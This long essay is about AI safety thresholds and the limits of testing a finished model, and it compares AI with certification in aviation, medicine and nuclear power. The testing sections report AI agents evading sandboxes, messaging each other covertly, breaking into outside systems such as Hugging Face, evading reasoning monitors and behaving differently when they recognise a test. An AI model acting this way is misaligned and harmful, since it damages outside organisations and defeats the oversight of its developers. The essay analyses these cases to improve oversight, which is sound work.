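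Mowshowitz also doubts that the tests would give warning of a sudden change, such as someone finding a way around the models' characteristic failures. Mowshowitz expects this to happen at some point and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." The objection is strong because the exercise measures what particular people achieved with particular tools. Teams reported operational problems that came from the surrounding software and not necessarily from the model. Better software or a better way of dividing up the work could raise the results after the tests are over.

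Recognising late that a model has reached CB-2 would perhaps not matter very much for ordinary users, because Anthropic plans to respond to CB-2 by applying protections at least as strong as those at CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and it already puts expanded safeguards on its general models. Theft of the weights is a bigger worry. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at level four of the five defined by the research organisation RAND, which is enough to resist well-funded attackers, but it does not promise to reach that level on its own.

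### Delays before training, before internal use and before release

Companies can also hold a model back when their published thresholds don't require it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several such steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to raise its standard of security and alignment first. Alignment means how reliably a model acts on the intentions and values of its developer and users. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic could extend it if progress by January was not good enough. The training run had not started, though some news reports described the postponement as a delayed release.

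A second restriction applies between training and internal use. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

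The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote, "We found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Of the three steps, this pause is the most like an ordinary threshold decision, since the company compared a safeguard with the abilities of models it already had. The pretraining delay is more unusual, since Anthropic assessed whether its own security and methods were ready for a model that nobody could yet test for dangerous abilities.

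These decisions took time and staff. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Investors didn't seem to mind, and the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that a delay always lowers a company's share price.

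Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post of the announcement, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Research continued during the pause, and Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only days. Amodei wants legislation that would impose some of these restrictions on every frontier company. For now, Anthropic decides how long each of its delays lasts.

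### The company as author and judge

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows the difficulty best. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress were at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation was a plausible reason.

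In July 2026 Anthropic clarified the second test. It decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made research much faster but other sources of progress declined, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress that keeps accelerating. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Four months later, Mowshowitz reported an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. The two sides may be talking about different quantities, since faster research doesn't necessarily double the rate at which models improve. Anthropic wrote the definition, clarified it and then ruled on a close case, but it made the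 clarification well before METR's estimate, so it did not change the rule to avoid that result.

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses the research threshold, and several of the company's strongest commitments depend on that label. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Its promises to delay training and release also concern highly capable models. If Anthropic sets that threshold too high, these commitments never take effect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review in other cases.

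Outside testers don't fill this gap. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days on five tasks, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. METR sought evidence about AI research capabilities and said it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic also commissions a review of its policy about once a year, but that reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that Google DeepMind's framework also relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

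Companies can also rewrite a framework when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026. Some revisions made it stricter, such as one that let the Trust request outside reviews. Others relaxed it, such as one in May 2025 that stopped requiring the security standard for CB-1 models to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than by stealing a model, and that few employees could manage such a theft. That may well be true, but an outside certifier could have asked for evidence before accepting the change.

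### Why developers want room to change their minds

Anthropic's case for flexibility rests partly on experience. Its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them in advance became impractical. Fixed tests can miss new dangers or flag a model that is nowhere near dangerous. Anthropic had once planned to keep a sixfold safety margin between its current models and the next threshold, but concluded that nobody knew enough about evaluation to say how large the margin should be. Detailed lists of safeguards also went out of date, so the company now asks for a convincing argument that the risk is low. These are good reasons to revise a test, but weaker reasons to let the developer approve its own revision.

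Anthropic's other argument is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on leading models. In February 2026 it therefore separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to weaken safety measures is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and the November delay shows that it sometimes does.

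OpenAI has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Such an exception makes a threshold depend partly on the least careful company in the market. OpenAI's earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties, rather than developers, to decide which companies must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this voluntarily until governments set up such a system.

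### Harms without a threshold

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for bias, loss of privacy, environmental damage or the treatment of data workers. Anthropic says it deliberately limits its policy to catastrophic risks and handles other concerns through its usage rules and research on social effects. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Discrimination by a hiring tool would usually fail that test, because each unfair rejection is far less severe than a pandemic and the harm builds up slowly.

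Companies can change which risks their thresholds cover, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Its first framework had a Critical level for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests. The company later decided that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and moved it to its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society would have to deal with part of the problem but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The usage rules may still prevent much of the harm, but they apply to customers after a model's release, whereas a threshold could have stopped OpenAI from releasing it.

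## What can tests on a finished model show, and what do they come too late for?

A company decides whether a model has reached a threshold mainly by testing it, usually in the last weeks before release. These tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it can't or won't. They also can't undo harm that happened during development.

### Counting rare failures

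A model that fails one task in 200 on average still has about a 22% chance of passing a test of 300 tasks without a failure, so a clean result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. It is more useful for estimating how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

If p is the chance of failure on each task, the chance of no failures in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. For large n this rate is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

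If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, 10 million uses would produce about 100,000 failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

Real tests are much smaller than that. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The simulation produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with no flags, it would only have shown that the rate of serious misbehaviour was below about 1 in 18,000, which allows roughly 560 failures in 10 million uses. Tests of long tasks are even harder to scale up. At ten hours each, 3 million trials would take about 3,400 years of running time, though a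 developer could run many at once.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models might have had internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. That is about 1 run in 23,500, and a random sample of 300 runs would have missed all six about 99% of the time.

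But four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, and all four hit the same company. Anthropic later rebuilt another of the scenarios as a test, and Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time. So a failure can be extremely rare across all tests but usual in one situation. A tester who repeated the same 300 tasks 10,000 times would have 3 million trials but know almost nothing about situations outside those tasks.

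### Abilities that a test doesn't bring out

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, more tools, more time to reason or extra training. A model may fail a test only because the tester didn't try hard enough. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites findings by Google DeepMind and OpenAI that adding tools and supporting software to a model can give it dangerous abilities, including deception and hacking. It also cites research in which extra training costing as little as $200 removed a model's safety mechanisms.

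Companies try to allow for this. In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI turns off the filters that normally block risky requests and uses versions of its models that refuse less. Some models in the July tests could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). In biology tests, models refuse some questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, and OpenAI counts each refusal as correct so that the score is an upper estimate.

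The July tests revealed an ability to collaborate that nobody had set out to measure. The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to communicate and began sharing discoveries and computing power. OpenAI believes this may have taken them well beyond what any single agent could do. A score for one agent working alone would have understated what many copies of the same model could do together.

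A model's success at a dangerous task is much stronger evidence than its failure. Success shows that the model has the ability, but after a failure a certifier can say only that this model didn't manage the task with the tools and effort used in the test.

### High scores and reliable behaviour

Some benchmarks have become too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can find new software vulnerabilities. A perfect score on a test of dangerous ability shows only the minimum a model can do. The model might have just managed the hardest task or might be able to do far more, so a company that needs to rule out that it has reached a higher threshold has to find a harder test.

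High scores can also hide unreliable behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems do well on many difficult tasks but struggle with some that seem simpler, such as counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors during longer tasks.

Small error rates add up when a product calls a model repeatedly. If each step of a ten-step job has an independent 3% chance of error, the whole job will be error-free only about 74% of the time.

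A single average score can't show both a model's best and worst performance, and both matter for safety. An attacker can keep trying, and a model that succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A hospital, by contrast, needs the model to be right on the first attempt with every patient.

### Models that recognise a test

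Running more trials won't make a test realistic if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Signs that models know when they are being evaluated have become more common since then. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more such signs. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

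These figures are hard to interpret. Testers look for awareness of being tested largely in the reasoning a model writes out while it works, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may be less aware of them, or its reasoning may just reveal less. A model could also notice a test and behave as it would have otherwise, so awareness is not in itself misbehaviour.

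A better check is to change the evidence the model sees and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked real systems while writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran the episode from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

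As a result, Anthropic had to correct its July claim that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. In September it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same computer output without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task.

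Newer models did better in a simulated version of the episode, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions in about 30% of runs. In each of those runs they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would have done on real systems. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and it calls building tests that represent real use an open research problem.

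### Measuring the effect on people

Some dangers depend on whether a model changes what people can do. A randomised trial can measure this directly. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without the model, then compare how many in each group succeed. Because the assignment is random, a large difference is unlikely to come from one group being more skilled.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial of this kind with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Such a trial comes closer than a written exam to measuring the ability a biology threshold concerns, because someone who can get a correct answer from a model may still be unable to do the lab work.

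The result doesn't show that the models had no effect, because a trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit. If the two groups are equal and about half the people in each succeed, the margin of error on the difference is around 16 percentage points. The study, published in February 2026, tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show whether a model from late 2026 would help more. Trials like this take too long to run in the few weeks before each release, so they are probably most useful for checking whether quicker tests predict real effects.

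### Harm before release

Some harm happens before anyone applies for permission to release a model. The clearest case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI later traced to behaviour that had started during training.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An agent gets internet access that it isn't supposed to have, and an internal team notices activity of this kind |
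| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| July 8–13 | With cybersecurity tests running again, agents regain contact and internet access and break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and the company says publicly that they were responsible |

A week after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was a research prototype it had never planned to release. A release check would therefore never have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but a release check would normally test that model with its safeguards on, and they were off during the tests.

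Checks during training might have caught the problem. OpenAI later found in its records that agents' unauthorised communication with each other and their attempts to probe the systems around them had both increased during a training run that contributed to the prototype. OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

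OpenAI also says it should have responded sooner to some early signs. An internal team saw some of the agents' activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that the agents had set up a way to exchange messages. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before training begins, an outside inspector could check whether a company has such a rule.

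In response, OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It has also moved one check earlier. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It eventually found four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems without permission. All four happened during cybersecurity tests of the kind Anthropic regularly runs before release. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it open. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published harmful software online, and 15 outside systems installed it.

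The earliest incident happened in January and involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, after missing it in its first search, and disclosed it on September 9, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. Another incident involved a research model that Anthropic didn't plan to release. In July, the company tried to contact three affected organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything.

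According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' intentions across the major AI companies, though OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July attack the most severe the company has found from its own models. Moving the tests to an outside body wouldn't remove the danger, so a certifier would need secure facilities as well as good tests. An outside partner had built the tests involved in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident during its own testing of Mythos 5.

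Making tests safer can make them less realistic. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations after Claude had submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions. This protects outsiders, but a model that will have web access in normal use may more easily recognise a test that lacks it.

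### Theft and money already spent

Once a model exists, someone can steal it, even if a regulator blocks its release, because copies remain on the developer's computers. The Centre for Future Generations points out that a company might build a dangerous model by accident, discover the danger in its own tests and decide not to release it, yet still lose it to a thief. It cites the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model as a precedent. Security therefore has to be in place, and a certifier can inspect it, before training produces anything worth stealing.

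Late findings also come after the developer has spent most of the money. Suppose a developer expects a model to cost $500 million to train, earn $900 million, and cause harm that costs the company $600 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Before training, the project would lose $200 million, so the developer should drop it. After training, the $500 million is already spent, and releasing the model leaves the company $300 million better off than shelving it.

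The company's estimate of the danger is the same in both cases, but the profitable decision is different, even if the company avoids the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what it has already cost). That fallacy would make matters worse, as would a launch date already promised to customers and investors. There are also fewer ways to fix a problem at this stage. A company that finds a fault in its training data can add a filter or do more post-training, but removing the cause may mean repeating months of work.

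Companies sometimes stop a model late in development. OpenAI shut down the prototype behind the July attack, but it had never expected to sell that prototype. Anthropic's November pause on releasing new frontier models is better evidence, because those models would have earned money. Late tests can change a decision, but a company has to give up more to act on them than on earlier tests.

### What only the finished product can show

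People use a model together with its instructions, filters and monitoring, which can greatly reduce the risk it poses. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. A certifier who tested only the model without these protections would badly overestimate the risk to ordinary users.

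The safeguards need testing too, and some fail. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the same behaviour reliably. Testers can find such differences only by running the model and its safeguards together.

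Late tests can also show whether a repair has worked. Another test based on the July attack gives a model a difficult or impossible task and an opportunity to go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its product safeguards did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the test after the attack, and an earlier test might well have left that situation out. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, and it expects that other gaps remain.

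The Centre for Future Generations concludes that governments should act before development by deciding which systems are too risky to build and requiring safety guarantees from developers. Its case against relying on late tests is persuasive, but hidden abilities are even harder to find before a model exists. At that stage, a regulator can examine forecasts, results from smaller models, and the developer's security, monitoring and rules for stopping a training run.

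## When does certification begin in aviation, medicine and nuclear power?

A manufacturer can start designing an airliner without permission, but well before the official test flights it agrees with the regulator on the rules the aircraft must meet. A drug company needs permission before it gives a new drug to the first volunteer. The owner of a nuclear power station needs permission before building it.

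| | Airliner | Medicine | Nuclear power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements set | Early in the project, in a list agreed with the manufacturer | In general rules, with details of the main trials usually agreed after phase II | Before construction, during assessment of the design |
| Evidence gathered | From design through flight tests | In the laboratory, then in three phases of human trials | In design analysis, then during construction and start-up tests |
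| First permission | To fly a test aircraft | To begin human trials | To build |
| Permission for normal use | Type certificate, then approvals for production and for each aircraft | Marketing approval | Operating licence, or a finding that the plant was built as licensed |

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the order its staff follow, encourages companies to brief the agency before they apply, especially about anything new or unusual in the design. The application must include a plan for showing that the aircraft meets the rules. If the plan suggests that the company doesn't understand the size of the task, the FAA should reject the application.

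The agency then draws up the certification basis, the list of requirements for this particular aircraft, and the company agrees to it. The requirements are normally the rules in force on the date of application, so engineers have a fixed target. The FAA adds new policy later only to address an unsafe feature that it has already ordered other manufacturers to change. An application for an airliner lasts five years unless the FAA agrees at the start to a longer period, according to the copy of the federal regulation on CustomsMobile. A company that needs more time must reapply or get an extension, and may then have to meet newer rules.

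When existing rules don't cover a new technology, the FAA writes special conditions for that one project, usually after public comment, and aims for the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. In the 1980s it did this for small aeroplanes with main structures made of composite materials. By 1993 it had enough experience to include composites in the general rules.

For each requirement, the company's plan must state how it will show compliance, for instance by a flight test, a ground test or an analysis. The plan can be incomplete at first, but the company must finish it before the formal testing phase. This makes it harder to choose a convenient test after seeing the results. Inspectors check that each test aircraft matches its drawings, the company flies it under an experimental certificate, and the FAA then authorises official test flights. The FAA issues the type certificate at the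 end. A separate production certificate covers the factory, and according to FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency starts reviewing the manufacturer's quality system in the first phase.

Test flights can't establish the level of safety that airliners need. A catastrophic failure of an aircraft system must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it, according to the reference article *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*. By the rule of three, showing this through flying alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method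 depends on the failures being independent and on engineers correctly judging which failures would be catastrophic.

Regulators look closely at how engineers develop flight software because it doesn't wear out like a sensor. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets the number of objectives software must meet by the worst effect a failure could have, from 26 for minor effects to 71 for a catastrophe. Reviewers can examine the plans before engineers write the code. Engineers must then trace each requirement to the code and to tests, but a neural network has no separate lines of code to match to each requirement. At the strictest level, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with ten yes-or-no conditions, that takes at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

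### Medicines

In the United States, a company first studies a new drug in the laboratory and usually tests it on animals. It sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a plan for the first human trial. The trial can begin if an ethics committee has approved it and the FDA doesn't object within 30 days. The company needs fairly little evidence at this point because few people will take the drug.

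Phase I tests for basic toxicity, typically in 20 to 80 people, most of them healthy. Phase II tests the drug in up to a few hundred patients to find a suitable dose and the first signs of benefit. Phase III tests safety and effectiveness in several hundred to several thousand patients. Before phase III, the company and the FDA usually meet to agree on what the main trials must show. This resembles agreeing on a certification basis, but it happens after human testing has begun, because before then nobody knows enough about the drug to choose the right measure.

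Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the regulator sees the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company. It then bases its decision on an enormous dossier. It often accepts a stand-in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour growth instead of survival, because it can be measured sooner. Whether it should do so is still disputed.

After approving a drug, the FDA can still require further studies, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. But a company's duties after approval are harder to enforce, because it has much less reason to hurry once its product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

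### Nuclear power

Britain assesses a reactor design separately from the proposed site. In a Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators examine the design in steps, before an operator commits to construction. After a successful assessment, the operator still needs a site licence before building. The regulator can also set hold points, such as the first loading of fuel, which the operator can't pass without consent.

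The traditional US route to licensing a nuclear plant has two stages, a construction permit and then an operating licence, so a company could finish a plant and then be unable to use it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost around $6 billion and was essentially complete by the mid-1980s. It never entered commercial service, largely because local authorities refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Their objection had little to do with how well the reactor was built, and settling it before construction would have been far cheaper.

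In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a licensing route that settles more questions in advance. The Commission can approve a site and certify a standard design, then issue a combined licence to build and operate. The licence lists the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass, with the criteria for each, and the operator can't load fuel until the Commission finds that the plant meets those criteria. Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia got its combined licence in February 2012 and that finding in August 2022. This late check is mainly on whether the company built what it had promised. The approach works for reactors because engineers can specify in advance what a correctly built one will do.

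### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 after about five years of certification. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Larger engines, mounted differently from those on the previous model, had made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, false readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS until the pilots lost control.

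Boeing handled much of the certification work itself. US law lets the FAA delegate tasks to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the company pays them. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification plans to Boeing, including those covering MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff in 2020, cites an internal Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

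The committee's staff also documented safety information that didn't reach the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the staff found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which later brought the aircraft down, but those concerns didn't reach the FAA either.

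Boeing had also made MCAS look less important than it was. In 2013 the company decided to describe the software as part of an existing system, partly because presenting it as new would have meant more certification work and pilot training. As a result, the FAA concentrated on the engines, spoilers and landing gear, AINonline (2020) reported. The agency received formal safety assessments of MCAS only in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into the process, and FAA managers told investigators that this timing wasn't unusual. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that Boeing had meanwhile given MCAS more power over the aircraft without submitting certification documents about the change.

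The FAA was involved from the start, but the description of the aircraft it was working from had gone out of date. An international panel of regulators concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals for certifying it (AINonline, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The panel also found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as one complete system (Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019). The rule against single faults should have stopped a design that depended on one sensor, but Boeing hadn't classed MCAS as safety-critical.

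The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. House staff concluded that the rules were fundamentally flawed, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. They were partly right, since Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator result. But Boeing also withheld information it should have reported, and starting certification earlier would not have fixed that.

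The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and allowed it to return in November 2020. Its review covered MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the aircraft (FAA, 2020). The revised software compares both sensors and acts only once each time they detect a high angle of attack. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and raises the penalties for pressuring employees who act for the FAA. The agency also used a technical advisory board when it recertified the MAX and set one up for the Boeing 777X. Among other things, these boards look for new features whose failure could be catastrophic and check that FAA specialists have reviewed the major issues, according to a library guide from Union College. Reform has been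 slow in places, and two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft.

### Why a veto leads to more testing

Carpenter and Ezell use "approval regulation" for a regime in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Both the testing and the power to refuse are necessary. A government that charges a fee to enter a market has a veto but learns nothing about the product, and one that only asks for test results can't stop a release. Even the FDA mostly inspects food without approving each new product, as Carpenter (2024) points out in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

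The regulator's veto leads companies to test more because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. Suppose a product would earn a company $100 million. If it were dangerous, the company would lose $50 million in lawsuits, and other people would suffer $1 billion of harm. The company makes money either way, so no test result could change its decision to sell the product, and it has no commercial reason to test.

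Now suppose a regulator will approve the product only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 10%, and everyone initially puts that chance at 30%. A safe product always passes the available test, and a dangerous one passes half the time. After one pass the chance of danger falls to about 18%, and after a second it falls to just under 10%. The company will now pay for two tests if together they cost less than about $74 million, its expected earnings from a product that has to pass both.

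The example also shows why the regulator has to know about every test. If the company could secretly run ten tests and submit only two passes, a dangerous product would get through about 99% of the time. Meta used a commercial version of this trick when it tested 27 private variants on the Arena leaderboard.

Drug companies have another reason to behave well. They make most of their profit from new products, so they will soon need another approval from the same regulator. AI developers release models even more often, so a regulator with a veto could probably rely on the same motive. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main cost of such a regime is the required testing, not the approval decision.

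### Which conditions hold for AI in 2026?

Approval regulation suits medicines partly because of the nature of medicines and their industry. Carpenter and Ezell found four ways in which frontier AI fits it badly: the product is hard to define, nobody can list the possible harms and assign probabilities to them, the harms may spread, and many organisations share in building and using a model. Writing in 2024, they said some of this could change.

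The product to be certified is harder to define for AI than for medicine. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. Carpenter and Ezell observed that further training or new surrounding software can change a model's risks, which makes it unclear when a modified model counts as new. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards, and OpenAI's July 2026 tests involved cooperating agents, so a regulator would now also have to decide whether it was approving a model, a product or a group of agents.

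The leading firms are easier for a regulator to identify and deal with than the many firms that adapt models with published weights. Carpenter and Ezell wanted companies to have staff who could answer to a regulator, and in 2024 they pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic as having people responsible for documenting work on catastrophic risk. Twelve companies now have safety policies that cover accountability. Training a model from scratch is also expensive, so there are few leading developers to keep track of. Carpenter and Ezell's condition holds much less well for firms that adapt published models, which can change a model's risks but often lack the original developer's expertise and knowledge of how the model was trained.

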